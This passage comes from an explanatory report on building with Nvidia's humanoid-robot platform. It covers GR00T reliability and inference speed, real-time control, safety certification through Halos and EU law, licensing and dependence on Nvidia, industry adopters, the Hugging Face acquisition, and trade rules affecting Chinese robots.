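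The success rate a factory needs depends on the robot's speed. Suppose one person looks after ten robots, each intervention takes a minute, and the person can spend half of each hour on interventions. Each robot can then fail three times an hour. At 60 brackets an hour, a success rate of 95% is enough. At 240 an hour, the robot needs 98.75%, and at 1,200 it needs 99.75%.

Showing that a robot is this reliable takes many trials. If it completes n trials without a failure, the team can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To support a claim of 98.75% reliability, the robot would have to place 240 brackets in a row without an error. A claim of 99.75% would require 1,200.

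Even a test of 1,200 brackets takes only five hours at one every 15 seconds, which is too short to reveal problems such as worn fingertips, a camera slowly working loose or a new delivery of oilier parts. 虎嗅网 concludes that neither GR00T 2 nor Claude Fable 5.2 has yet been shown to run stably for long periods in complex industrial settings. The industry hasn't agreed on how to measure such work. In October, AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese maker of humanoids, proposed a measure called Worken for productive work by robots in real environments. Until there is a standard, a factory can test the robot on the factory's own parts for several weeks, counting the good brackets and the interventions and recording how many minutes each intervention takes.

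## Running the software on the robot and keeping people safe

A policy that does well in trials still needs other software to move the robot's joints at the right moment. The robot also needs a way to protect anyone who walks up to the bench.

### From a camera image to a fingertip

Suppose the Agile ONE SN is standing at the bench and someone tells it to put a bracket in the tray. Each movement goes through four stages:

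1. The cameras record images, typically 30 times a second, and software passes the latest ones to GR00T with the current joint angles.
2. GR00T predicts a short series of arm and hand movements.
3. A whole-body controller turns these into targets for all the joints, including the legs and waist, so that the robot keeps its balance while it reaches. Such controllers commonly run between 50 and a few hundred times a second.
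4. Motor controllers compare each joint's position with its target and adjust the torque, up to 1,000 times a second.

This is a common arrangement for humanoids. For the Agile ONE SN, the launch reports give a rate only for the hands.

The third stage matters because reaching can tip a robot over. If a 40 kg humanoid holds a 3 kg load half a metre in front of itself, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 3 × 0.5 / 43, or about 3.5 cm. A small robot's foot may extend only 10 cm in front of the ankle, so the load uses about a third of that distance, and the controller has to move the hips back to compensate. A 200 g bracket shifts the centre of mass by only 2.5 mm, but the robot's arm is much heavier and also moves the centre forward when it reaches.

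Developers can train a whole-body controller by reinforcement learning, much as the Microduck's walk was trained, but with hand movements added to the command. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* describes a workflow for this called Agile (not to be confused with the Agile ONE robot), which supports the Unitree G1. Rojas presents whole-body control as one system for walking, balancing and handling objects, instead of a separate controller for each. This can coordinate the arms and legs better, but a fault can affect all of them at once.

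The fast motor controllers let the hand respond between predictions. If GR00T's actions are 20 milliseconds apart, a 1,000 Hz controller runs 20 times per action. Suppose a finger should close by 2 degrees in that time, or 0.1 degrees per cycle. If the finger touches the bracket after seven cycles, the controller can hold it there at the right force without waiting for another image.

### How fast must GR00T be?

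Each prediction contains 16 actions and the robot carries out 50 actions a second, so one prediction covers 16/50 = 0.32 seconds. If the next prediction arrives later than that, the robot runs out of actions and the hand stops in mid-air.

In practice the limit is stricter, because the image gets older while the network calculates. Suppose each prediction takes L milliseconds and the robot starts a new one, with a new image, as soon as the previous one is ready. The first prediction covers the 320 milliseconds after its image. The second arrives 2L milliseconds after the first image, so the movement is continuous only if 2L is at most 320, or L is at most 160.

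Jetson AI Lab's tutorial *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* gives measured times for the model on the kind of computer both reference humanoids carry. NVIDIA published another set of times on the GR00T 1.7 model card. Both tests used one camera and four rounds of noise removal.

| Software | Tutorial | Model card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, unoptimised | 126 ms | 145 ms |
| PyTorch, compiled | 105 ms | 128 ms |
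| TensorRT, 16-bit numbers | 81 ms | 94 ms |
| TensorRT, 8-bit numbers | 44 ms | – |
| TensorRT, mixed 4-bit and 8-bit numbers | 40 ms | – |

Researchers usually write and train networks in PyTorch, and TensorRT is Nvidia's software for running them faster. The two fastest versions also calculate some values once and reuse them in all four rounds. The tutorial used a newer version of the Jetson's system software, which probably explains most of the difference between the columns.

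Every time in the table is below 160 milliseconds, but some are close to that limit. At 126 milliseconds, the first six actions are out of date when the prediction arrives, and the robot's software should skip them. When Jetson AI Lab ran the model over whole recorded tasks, the unoptimised version averaged 214 milliseconds per step, which is too slow, while the fastest version averaged 45. The humanoids also have wrist cameras, and each extra image requires more computation.

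A laboratory should therefore plan to use TensorRT. This takes some programming, because the server that comes with GR00T runs only the PyTorch version. The team should then repeat its bracket trials. Using 4-bit numbers raised the average error in the predicted actions by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0158. Jetson AI Lab says task success was on par with the original but gives no success rates.

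Other measurements suggest that about 45 milliseconds is realistic for models of this size. *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX*, a forum post by an independent developer, reports 41 to 45 milliseconds for GR00T 1.6. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* reports 49 milliseconds for π0.5, a rival model. None of these times apply to GR00T 2, which also predicts images and could be much slower.

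A longer prediction would relax the limit. According to Yotta Labs (2026), GR00T 1.7 predicts 40 actions at a time, which would cover 0.8 seconds at the same rate. But if the robot carried out all 40 before using a new image, it could spend most of a second reaching for a bracket that had already slipped away.

### What Jetson Thor's specifications guarantee

Jetson Thor's peak speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second applies to 4-bit numbers. A network can approach that speed only if its weights arrive from memory quickly enough. GR00T 1.7 has three billion weights, which take up 6 GB as 16-bit numbers. IGX Thor, a related Nvidia computer with the same peak speed, can read 273 GB a second. At that rate, reading all the weights once takes 22 milliseconds, long enough for 45 trillion operations at peak speed. Storing the weights as 4-bit numbers cuts the reading time to 5.5 milliseconds,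 which is one reason the compressed model is faster.

The 128 GB of memory leaves plenty of room for a planning model or mapping software alongside GR00T. It doesn't make GR00T faster, though, and programs that share the memory can slow one another down. Developers can divide Jetson Thor's graphics processor into separate parts, so that a mapping program can't take over the part that runs GR00T.

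Heat is another limit. The computer can draw up to 130 watts, and the tutorial's tests ran in its highest power mode with the processor speeds fixed. A battery-powered humanoid may not be able to sustain that mode in a warm factory. The laboratory should run its own policy for an hour before relying on the published times, and record the slowest predictions as well as the average.

### Isaac OS and deterministic timing

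Isaac OS should connect these stages with deterministic timing, which means each calculation always finishes by its deadline, even when the computer is busy. The contents of the commands can still vary because GR00T starts each prediction from random noise, so two identical images can lead to slightly different movements.

NVIDIA's *Introducing Holoscan 5* (2026) came out on 20 October, the day before the Berlin announcement. Version 5 adds robot control to Holoscan's sensor processing, so Isaac OS presumably builds on this version.

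NVIDIA (2026) demonstrates Holoscan 5 on a small robot arm from Seeed Studio. The motors supply just enough torque to support the arm's weight, so a person can easily guide it by hand. The program reads the joints, calculates the torques and sends them to the motors 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds for each cycle.

In such a loop, the slowest cycles matter more than the average. A common measure is the 99.99th percentile, the time that only one cycle in 10,000 exceeds. At 400 cycles a second, a cycle that slow occurs about every 25 seconds, and if it were late enough, a person guiding the arm would feel a twitch each time. Reserving one processor core for the loop cut the 99.99th-percentile time by a factor of about 5 for a C++ program and 9.6 for a Python program.

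Holoscan also runs the steps of a control loop in sequence on one thread, which avoids the delay of passing data between threads. Developers specify when each step should run, and the software checks this schedule for configuration errors before the robot moves.

Its queues drop the oldest data, which is especially useful for camera images because it prevents a backlog. If a camera takes 30 images a second and GR00T needs 126 milliseconds for each prediction, GR00T can process only about eight images a second. If a queue kept every image in order, GR00T would have processed 79 of 300 images after ten seconds, and the robot would be reacting to a scene more than seven seconds old.

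These are sound methods, but one arm on a desk is a much easier case than a humanoid with 71 joints. Nvidia has not published comparable measurements for Isaac OS on the Agile ONE SN.

### Where ROS fits in

In ROS, a robot's software consists of separate programs that exchange messages. One might publish camera images, another the position of a bracket, and a third the arm's planned path. This makes it easy to replace one part, and developers have written many ROS packages. Washabaugh puts the number of ROS users at nearly 1.3 million.

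Isaac ROS 5.0 adds faster versions of some of these parts. FoundationPose, which finds an object's position and orientation, now runs up to 5.5 times faster, according to Washabaugh. Nvidia also contributed a standard data-handling interface to ROS itself, so that programs can share images efficiently across different processors, including those made by other companies. A group that already uses ROS might sensibly keep it for cameras and path planning and use Isaac OS or Holoscan for the fast control loop.

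Isaac ROS also has more code that outsiders can inspect. Nvidia's Isaac ROS page on GitHub listed 58 code repositories in early 2026, many of them public. By June, Nvidia had also published Holoscan's development kit and its sensor software under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The October reports don't mention a licence for Isaac OS or a place to download it. According to 杨, Hexagon Robotics and Bear Robotics are already developing robots with Isaac OS, so they probably have some version of it.

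Whichever software it chooses, the laboratory can test it by connecting the real onboard computer to a simulated humanoid before using the physical robot. If a command arrives late during the test, only the simulated robot falls. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing, and the car-parts maker Magna does it with Isaac ROS and Isaac Sim.

### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

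The emergency stop on a factory arm can cut power to its motors, and brakes then hold the arm in place. A standing humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls without power.

If the 1.4 m Agile ONE SN toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.4 m/s (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.4)). If its knees gave way, the fall would be slower but harder to predict. If it fell with an arm stretched out above its head, it could hit someone about 1.8 m away.

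In a better stop, the robot would lower whatever it is holding and crouch or sit down before cutting the power. But it needs working motors, sensors and balance software to do this, and a failure in one of those may be the reason for the stop. Engineers have to decide separately what the robot should do if a camera fails, a knee motor overheats or the main computer crashes. If the computer crashes, the best available protection may be a gantry or an empty area around the robot.

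### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

A conventional safety function might be one rule, such as "stop if a person comes within two metres". Engineers can list the ways the sensor, wiring and processor could fail and estimate how often each failure would go undetected. But nobody can inspect GR00T's billions of weights and work out what the robot will do in every situation.

Testing alone can't fill the gap. A common target for industrial safety functions is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule used for the bracket trials, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running continuously. If Agile Robots built 2,000 humanoids and ran them day and night, the test would take about two months, but post-training for a new bracket would create a different policy and the count would start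 again. The hours would also have to include the rare events that cause accidents, such as a child wandering into the room.

Engineers therefore usually add a monitor that runs independently of the policy. It might use separate sensors to measure the hand's speed and the distance to the nearest person, and slow the robot if the hand moves too fast or the person is too close. Because the monitor is simple enough to certify, developers can make the policy as complicated as they like.

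A safety monitor works well on a factory arm because it can always stop the motors. A humanoid's safe response depends on balance, which a learned controller may be handling. The monitor can limit the force of the hands, but that doesn't keep the robot upright. NVIDIA leaves this work to users of GR00T 1.7, who must add their own safeguards and test the complete system before deployment.

### What Halos and IGX Thor add

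Halos began as Nvidia's safety system for self-driving cars. *NVIDIA Isaac, Omniverse, and Halos to aid European robotics developers* (Demaitre, 2025) reported its extension to robots in June 2025. Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian said then the big difference between the two fields was their maturity. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) covered the launch of a fuller product on 22 June 2026.

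The robot's main computer is IGX Thor. Alongside the processors that run AI models, it has a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, which Nvidia calls a safety island. If GR00T freezes the main computer, the safety island can still send a stop signal. Nvidia describes it as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels in the standard IEC 61508. "Capable" means that a manufacturer can use the part in a system of that level, but the whole robot still has to qualify.

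Halos can also use cameras on the walls. Software tracks people and machines through several cameras, discards reports that arrive too late, and checks for blocked lenses or unfamiliar lighting. A program on the safety island then decides whether the robot should slow down or stop. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its own sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so the system switches off the forklift's safety functions while it is inside and the cameras show no workers nearby. The system switches them back on if someone approaches or the camera images become unreliable. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, has inspected this concept.

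Cameras on the walls would help at the bracket bench too, because a robot looking into a bin may not see a person behind it. But the humanoid needs a long warning so that it has time to crouch. Suppose detection takes half a second and crouching takes two more. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 4 m in that time. A falling robot can reach another 1.8 m, so the cameras must detect people almost 6 m away, which is beyond the walls of many laboratories. The forklift results don't apply to the humanoid, because a forklift can stop much more simply.

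The last part of Halos is an inspection laboratory run by Nvidia and accredited by the American body ANAB. Its experts check whether a manufacturer has integrated the safety components correctly. The manufacturer then takes their report to an outside certification company for final approval. This could save a lot of repeated work, but the outside approval is stronger evidence because Nvidia also sells the components.

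Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that in June TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor, the Halos software and the sensor connection to see whether they were ready for certification. Halos Core, the base software, was already certified, but to the car standard ISO 26262. Developers could get it only through early access.

The American company Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, has made the most public progress. It is building IGX Thor and Halos into its system for detecting people and has joined the inspection laboratory. The Agile ONE SN is well behind because its Halos integration is still only planned.

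Halos for Robotics runs on IGX Thor, but the Agile ONE SN carries Jetson Thor. The reports don't specify whether Agile Robots would add a second computer, replace the first or connect the robot to an IGX Thor in the room. Buyers also lack a description of what the robot does after an emergency stop, a list of the faults its monitors can detect, and a safety certificate for the complete machine. Until Agile Robots supplies these, the laboratory should assume the humanoid has no proven way to protect people beside it.

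### Standards and law

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, fences and the robot's task. A laboratory can use the standard to address many hazards at the bench, such as trapped fingers and sharp brackets. But it mainly concerns arms, which usually stay in place when they stop.

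ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap by setting safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. It was still in development in June 2026, when NVIDIA listed itself as an active contributor. The company also leads work on IEC 61508 and on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned specification for AI in safety functions. Until ISO 25785-1 is ready, each manufacturer has to define a safe stop for a humanoid and justify that definition.

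The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. The Agile ONE SN is due in early 2027, so the new rules will probably cover most deliveries. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them and document the result before selling the robot. Following an ISO standard can help, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot meets the law.

If a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation requires an outside body to assess it. The robot may avoid this requirement if GR00T only moves brackets and a conventional monitor protects people. It is less clear whether a learned balance controller counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training. RoboTTT's weights change as the robot works, so it would fit the description better if it were used for safety.

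The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A humanoid sold by the hundred may not qualify, and employers have duties towards their staff even if it does. A university should ask Agile Robots for the robot's declaration of conformity before ordering.

### Reported accidents and security flaws

There is little public evidence about injuries from humanoids. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, sued the company. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure said that the allegations were false and that it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit doesn't prove his claims, and the malfunction he described damaged a door rather than a person, but the force is plausible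 for a machine with motors strong enough to carry its own weight.

Security flaws are better documented. In September 2025, two researchers published an attack on several Unitree robots, including the G1. The robots shared a built-in encryption key for setting up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the onboard computer. An infected robot could then attack others nearby. Unitree replied that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners.

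A laboratory with a G1 or an H2 Plus should first confirm with Unitree that its robot has the fix. It should also keep the robot on a separate network and switch off Bluetooth when nobody needs it. An attacker who controls the main computer can send any command to the arms, including ones GR00T would never produce. A monitor on a separate processor could still limit the arms' speed and force if the attacker can't reprogram it through the same connection.

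## Deciding whether to build on the platform

Most of the Isaac software is free to download, but it works best on computers that Nvidia sells. A university laboratory that wants one robot for its bracket job can accept that dependence fairly easily. A company that plans to sell a thousand robots to factories has more to lose if Nvidia later changes its prices or terms.

### What "open" means for each part

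Nvidia uses "open" for code that anyone may change and resell, and also for models and data that come with fewer rights. Omniverse, listed in the table, is Nvidia's software for building 3D simulations.

| Part | Licence | What users can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac Lab | BSD 3-Clause | Change the code and sell products that contain it | Some features need Isaac Sim |
| Isaac Sim | Apache 2.0 for its own code | The same | Needs Omniverse components with separate Nvidia terms |
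| Newton | Apache 2.0 | The same | Runs fast only on Nvidia graphics processors |
| GR00T 1.7 | Allows commercial use | Download the model, post-train it and use it in products | Not all of the training data is public |
| GR00T 2 | Not stated as of 18 November | Depends on the licence | Nvidia promised the weights for December |
| Isaac OS | "Open source", but no licence named | Unclear | The October reports give no place to download it |
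| Human 1M | Not named in the launch reports | Download 100,000 hours of data | Full dataset only for Cosmos Coalition partners |
| SimReady library | Not named in the launch reports | Download more than 2,000 assets | Commercial rights unclear |
| Halos Core | Early access | Registered developers can try it | Not yet generally available |

The BSD and Apache licences let people sell products containing the code as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. If Nvidia stopped publishing Isaac Lab next year, a laboratory could go on using and repairing the copy it had.

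GR00T 1.7 is open in the narrower sense that a company can adapt the trained model. Without all of the training data, the company can't repeat the original training or check whether the data included a particular object or factory.

Isaac OS is the hardest to judge. Publishing code doesn't by itself give other people the right to change or sell it, so a robot maker should read the licence before designing a product around the runtime. Most of Halos is at an earlier stage, but NVIDIA has open-sourced one part, a blueprint for monitoring safety from outside the robot.

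Newton depends on Nvidia's hardware even though its licence is open. Anyone may rewrite it for another company's graphics processors, but that could take skilled engineers many months, and they would have to update their work for each new version.

### What each buyer pays for

| | University laboratory | Factory-robot maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Isaac Lab, GR00T 1.7, ROS, the public part of Human 1M | The same software, and datasets whose licences allow commercial use |
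| Must be bought | A robot, a graphics card or rented computing, operators' time | A computer for every robot, training computers, engineers, safety certification |
| Replaceable | GR00T, the simulator, the runtime | The same, and the onboard computer while the robot is still being designed |
| Ties to Nvidia | The reference humanoid's Jetson Thor, and models optimised for it | The same computer in every robot sold, and a safety system built on IGX Thor |

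The laboratory can leave the platform easily if it keeps its original recordings. Its 100 demonstrations are in Hugging Face's LeRobot format, so the team could use them to train the rival model π0.5. Writing a new configuration, training the model and repeating the bracket trials might take two or three weeks. Moving the simulated bench to another physics engine would take longer because the team would have to retune the contact settings.

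The laboratory probably doesn't need a DGX Station either. Nvidia designed the three Berlin workflows for that machine, but one workstation graphics card was enough for the lighter form of post-training with GR00T N1. A sensible plan is to start now with the free software and an arm the laboratory already owns, and order a humanoid once the price and safety documents are available.

Whether Nvidia's platform saves a robot maker money depends on how many robots it builds. When Nvidia launched Jetson Thor in August 2025, the module cost $2,999 in orders of 1,000, so the computers for 1,000 robots would cost about $3 million. Suppose a maker would otherwise spend $5 million on its own simulator and pretrained model, but would save $2,000 per robot by using a rival's computer. Nvidia's platform would then be cheaper if the maker built fewer than 2,500 robots. A start-up may never sell that many,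 but Unitree would pass that number in under six months at its 2025 rate. The $5 million and $2,000 figures are assumptions, and Rojas notes that Nvidia has not disclosed prices for the wider GR00T updates.

The maker can also train a small walking policy in Isaac Lab, export it to a file and run it on another company's chip, much as the Microduck runs its policies on a Rockchip processor. This is harder with a model as large as GR00T, which needs a powerful onboard computer and software optimised for it.

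Safety certification could tie a maker to the platform more than anything else. If a maker builds its robot's protective functions on Halos and IGX Thor, an outside body will assess the robot with those parts. Switching to another computer later, even a cheaper one, would mean repeating much of the assessment. The maker should therefore compare safety computers before it starts certification.

### Which adopters have robots doing paid work?

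Rojas describes several of the European integrations as production uses rather than research demonstrations. But most of them are still development work, and some don't involve a learned policy.

| Company | Nvidia technology | Purpose | Public evidence of paid work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABB Robotics | Omniverse | Simulating robot installations before building them | Integration in progress |
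| KUKA | Omniverse | The same | Use reported, without numbers |
| Sereact, on Universal Robots arms | GR00T and Cosmos Transfer | Handling goods | No numbers for robots using GR00T |
| Bear Robotics | GR00T, Isaac OS and Jetson Thor | Warehouse work and returns | 5,000 customer sites, but for the whole company |
| Agility | Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | Training the humanoid Digit | Digit works for GXO and Schaeffler |

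ABB is connecting Omniverse to its own programming software, RobotStudio, for virtual commissioning, in which an engineer builds a copy of the production line on a computer and runs the robot's program there. The test might show that the arm would hit a fence. Moving the fence on screen takes a minute and avoids a change on the factory floor that can stop work for a day. Virtual commissioning saves money even if the robot runs only conventional programs, so ABB's and KUKA's adoption is not evidence that GR00T works.

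Sereact and Bear Robotics offer more direct tests of the model. Sereact uses GR00T in training Cortex, its system for handling goods. Bear is post-training GR00T through its Kino-2 system. *Bear Robotics Launches KINO-2 Through Engineering Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) cites the company's experience at more than 5,000 customer sites. Bear launched Kino-2 only in October, so nearly all of that experience must come from its earlier robots and software.

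Agility's Digit is the clearest working deployment. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes how Agility trains the robot with Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab and uses it at GXO, a logistics company, and Schaeffler, a German maker of industrial parts. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. GXO had signed the commercial agreement 17 months earlier, and the average over that period was about 200 totes per calendar day, which a person moving one a minute could match in less than three and a half hours.

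Digit is therefore good evidence that a humanoid trained with Isaac's simulation tools can do paid work, though slowly. A factory can't judge from Digit how GR00T would perform, because the case study is about Agility's own whole-body control model.

Other names on the adopter lists need similar care, because a company can appear whether it has rebuilt its main product around Isaac or only tried one tool. The Robot Report adds Ambi Robotics, FieldAI, Skild AI and RLWRLD to the partners using Nvidia's November releases. 杨 lists Pollen Robotics as using Isaac tools for small educational robots, but the Microduck's published training code uses MuJoCo.

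Nvidia also has a financial interest in some adopters. Agility Robotics confirms that Nvidia's venture capital arm took part in its third major funding round, and Agility's merger announcement, carried by I-Connect007, lists Nvidia among the investors. Agility's praise for Nvidia's tools therefore isn't an independent recommendation, though the investment doesn't make the GXO deployment less real.

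### The main alternatives

Figure AI develops a robot model, Helix, for its own humanoids. A factory can get a robot and its software from one supplier, so it's clear who has to fix a failure. But a university can't download Helix to study it, and another manufacturer can't put it in a competing robot.

Figure has published unusually detailed numbers for factory work. In November 2025, it reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 parts an hour. These numbers are self-reported and cover one repeated task, but the Berlin reports contain nothing comparable for GR00T.

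Choosing Figure wouldn't avoid Nvidia. In March 2026, Nvidia named Figure among the companies building on its technology. It also invested in Figure's 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $39 billion, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* (2025). Nvidia can therefore profit from Figure's closed system as well as from GR00T.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models fall between the two. In September 2025, the company offered developers its robot reasoning model through an online service, but limited the model that produces movements to selected partners. A laboratory would have to ask for access to the movement model, and a robot maker would need terms that still cover its robots after it sells them. An online model is also poorly suited to tightening a robot's grip on a slipping bracket, because a network delay can last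 longer than the slip.

For the laboratory, the closest substitute for GR00T is Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The company has published the model's weights and code, with the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. π0.5 clearly beat GR00T 1.7 in RoboDojo's tests on real robots, and it runs at a practical speed on Jetson Thor. But according to the instructions published with the code, π0.5 also needs an Nvidia graphics card, so the laboratory would still rely on Nvidia's chips if it switched models.

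RoboParty's RP1, a humanoid with open hardware, is an alternative to the Agile ONE SN but not to the model. A laboratory can study the RP1's design and make or modify parts. If a finger mount breaks, a student may be able to print a replacement instead of waiting for the manufacturer. But the laboratory also takes on more of the assembly, repair and safety work that a reference humanoid is meant to spare it. It could still train the robot in Nvidia's Isaac Lab.

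### Lower costs or too much dependence?

Rojas argues that a common platform could make automation cheaper because robot makers would share a pretrained model and simulation tools instead of each building their own. If ten companies each spent $5 million on a simulator, they would pay $50 million for ten programs that do much the same thing. With one shared simulator, they could spend more of that money on grippers or testing. If one company fixed an error in the contact calculations, the other nine could use the correction.

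Shared tools are also most useful to small companies and universities, because they can't afford the hundreds of data-centre processors that Nvidia uses to train GR00T. Engineers who know Isaac Lab can change employers without learning a new system, and factory operators can compare two robots in the same simulated building.

The danger is that Nvidia could gain power over every stage of the work. It already supplies the simulator, the pretrained model, the onboard computer and the safety computer. If most robot makers depended on all four, Nvidia could raise the price of Jetson Thor and leave them to pay it or spend a year adapting their software. A fault in a widely used version of GR00T could also affect many brands of robot at once.

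Open licences limit this power but don't eliminate it. Nvidia can't take back a copy of Isaac Lab, and if it tried to charge for the next version, users could develop the old one together. They would find it much harder to replace Nvidia's graphics processors and the engineers who write software for them.

For now, the lower costs outweigh the risk of dependence on the platform for most laboratories, which can switch within weeks. The case is weaker for a manufacturer that has to support its robots for ten years. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by training one rival model on the same data, testing it on another company's computer once a year and recording how long the switch took. If that time grew from a month to a year, the manufacturer would know that leaving the platform was becoming harder.

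### The Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia does not yet own Hugging Face. It agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy the company for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to a programme that gives employees shares to encourage them to stay. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the deal still needed regulators' approval and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

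The purchase matters to robot developers because Hugging Face hosts the public part of Human 1M and the SimReady library, maintains LeRobot and owns Pollen Robotics. After the purchase, Nvidia would control the main place where developers find alternatives to GR00T.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) lists three commitments Nvidia made in a filing to the US financial regulator: Hugging Face will stay open, users can keep uploading and downloading the models and data they choose, and other chipmakers will keep their support. The site traces a fourth promise, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computers, to Jensen Huang's personal social media account. Huang also made that promise in a post on Nvidia's corporate blog, so it isn't only a personal one, but it lacks the weight of the filing.

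For three weeks, it was unclear how much Huang's word would count. He resigned as chief executive on 11 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, replaced him temporarily. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and he returned to the post on 1 December. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the changes had not stopped the deal.

None of the four promises covers what Nvidia may learn from the platform. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that ownership would let Nvidia see which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download. If several robot makers suddenly downloaded a rival's model for handling cables, Nvidia could notice months before their products appeared. A promise to keep such records from Nvidia's product teams would address this concern better than a general promise of openness.

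The price Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face gives it a reason to use its position. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia is paying mainly for a strategic position in open-source AI. To earn the money back, Nvidia needs either very fast growth at Hugging Face or more sales of its other products, such as chips. It could encourage those sales without breaking a promise, for instance by making its own computers the easiest option on each model's page.

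SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round. They would receive part of the sale price but lose their stake in a host that none of the chipmakers controls.

The US Department of Justice is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of an important distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the department has also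 been investigating Nvidia's wider business practices for years.

方 (2026) reports in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that, as of 29 October, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a "second request", a formal demand for more information that lengthens a merger review. The inquiry was therefore at an early stage, and officials could still approve the deal, attach conditions or try to block it.

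A laboratory can protect itself by keeping local copies of what it uses. The weights of GR00T 1.7 take up only about 6 GB. But if each hour of video from one camera takes 1 GB, the public part of Human 1M, with its three views, would fill 300 TB, so most groups could save only a small selection.

### Nvidia's investment in Agile Robots

Nvidia also owns part of Agile Robots, the company that makes its second reference humanoid. On 12 November 2026, Agile Robots announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion. SoftBank led the round, and Nvidia, Hitachi and T.Capital took part (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*).

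It is unclear how much of the money came from Nvidia. If the valuation includes the new investment, all the investors in the round together bought about 5.9% of the company, so Nvidia bought less than that. A stake that size is far from control, but Nvidia now gains if the Agile ONE SN sells well, which is one more reason to want independent tests of the robot.

The funding makes it more likely that Agile Robots will still be in business to supply spare parts in a few years. The company recently opened a factory for humanoid robots near Munich and plans to spend the money on adding manufacturing capacity and expanding in the United States and elsewhere.

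Its production figures are confusing, however. Stanciuc reports that Agile Robots expects to make about 2,000 humanoids in 2026 and perhaps two or three times as many in 2027. Reuters reported in October that the company planned to make 1,000 to 2,000 of the smaller humanoids in 2027. The first figure may include the full-size Agile ONE, or one of the reports may have the wrong year. Both figures are production forecasts, not counts of robots in use. Audi is still testing the company's latest systems. Agile Robots' chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, named battery life, weight distribution and the quality of real-world training data as unsolved problems.

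### Chinese robots and parts

Trade rules could affect the two reference humanoids differently, because the H2 Plus is a Chinese robot and the Agile ONE SN is a German one with Chinese hands. A rule against complete Chinese robots would affect only the H2 Plus, but one that also covered Chinese components could affect both.

In May 2025, members of a US congressional committee on China asked the government to investigate Unitree. That September, the Commerce Department opened a national security investigation, which can lead to tariffs, into imports of robots and industrial machinery from all countries. A 25% tariff, for example, would add $25,000 to an H2 Plus imported at $100,000. An American laboratory should ask for a quote that includes all duties and specifies who pays if they rise before delivery.

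Restrictions on public money could matter more to universities than tariffs. A US law passed in 2023 bars federal agencies from buying Chinese drones and limits the use of federal grants for them. It doesn't cover humanoids, but a similar law for ground robots could leave a laboratory with a machine it couldn't use in federally funded work. A laboratory should check its grant conditions before ordering either robot, and ask Agile Robots whether it could supply hands from another country.

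In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act apply to robots from any country. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws in products with digital parts, but most of its obligations begin on 11 December 2027, after the first Agile ONE SN deliveries. In January 2026, the European Commission also proposed rules that could restrict equipment from high-risk foreign suppliers in critical sectors. A robot maker with customers in those sectors should check whether the final rules would cover a Chinese hand on a German robot.

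China can also intervene in European robotics. Stanciuc reports that Chinese regulators blocked SoftBank's planned $5.4 billion purchase of ABB's robotics business. A European robot maker therefore has to consider decisions in Beijing as well as Washington and Brussels, even if it assembles all its robots at home.
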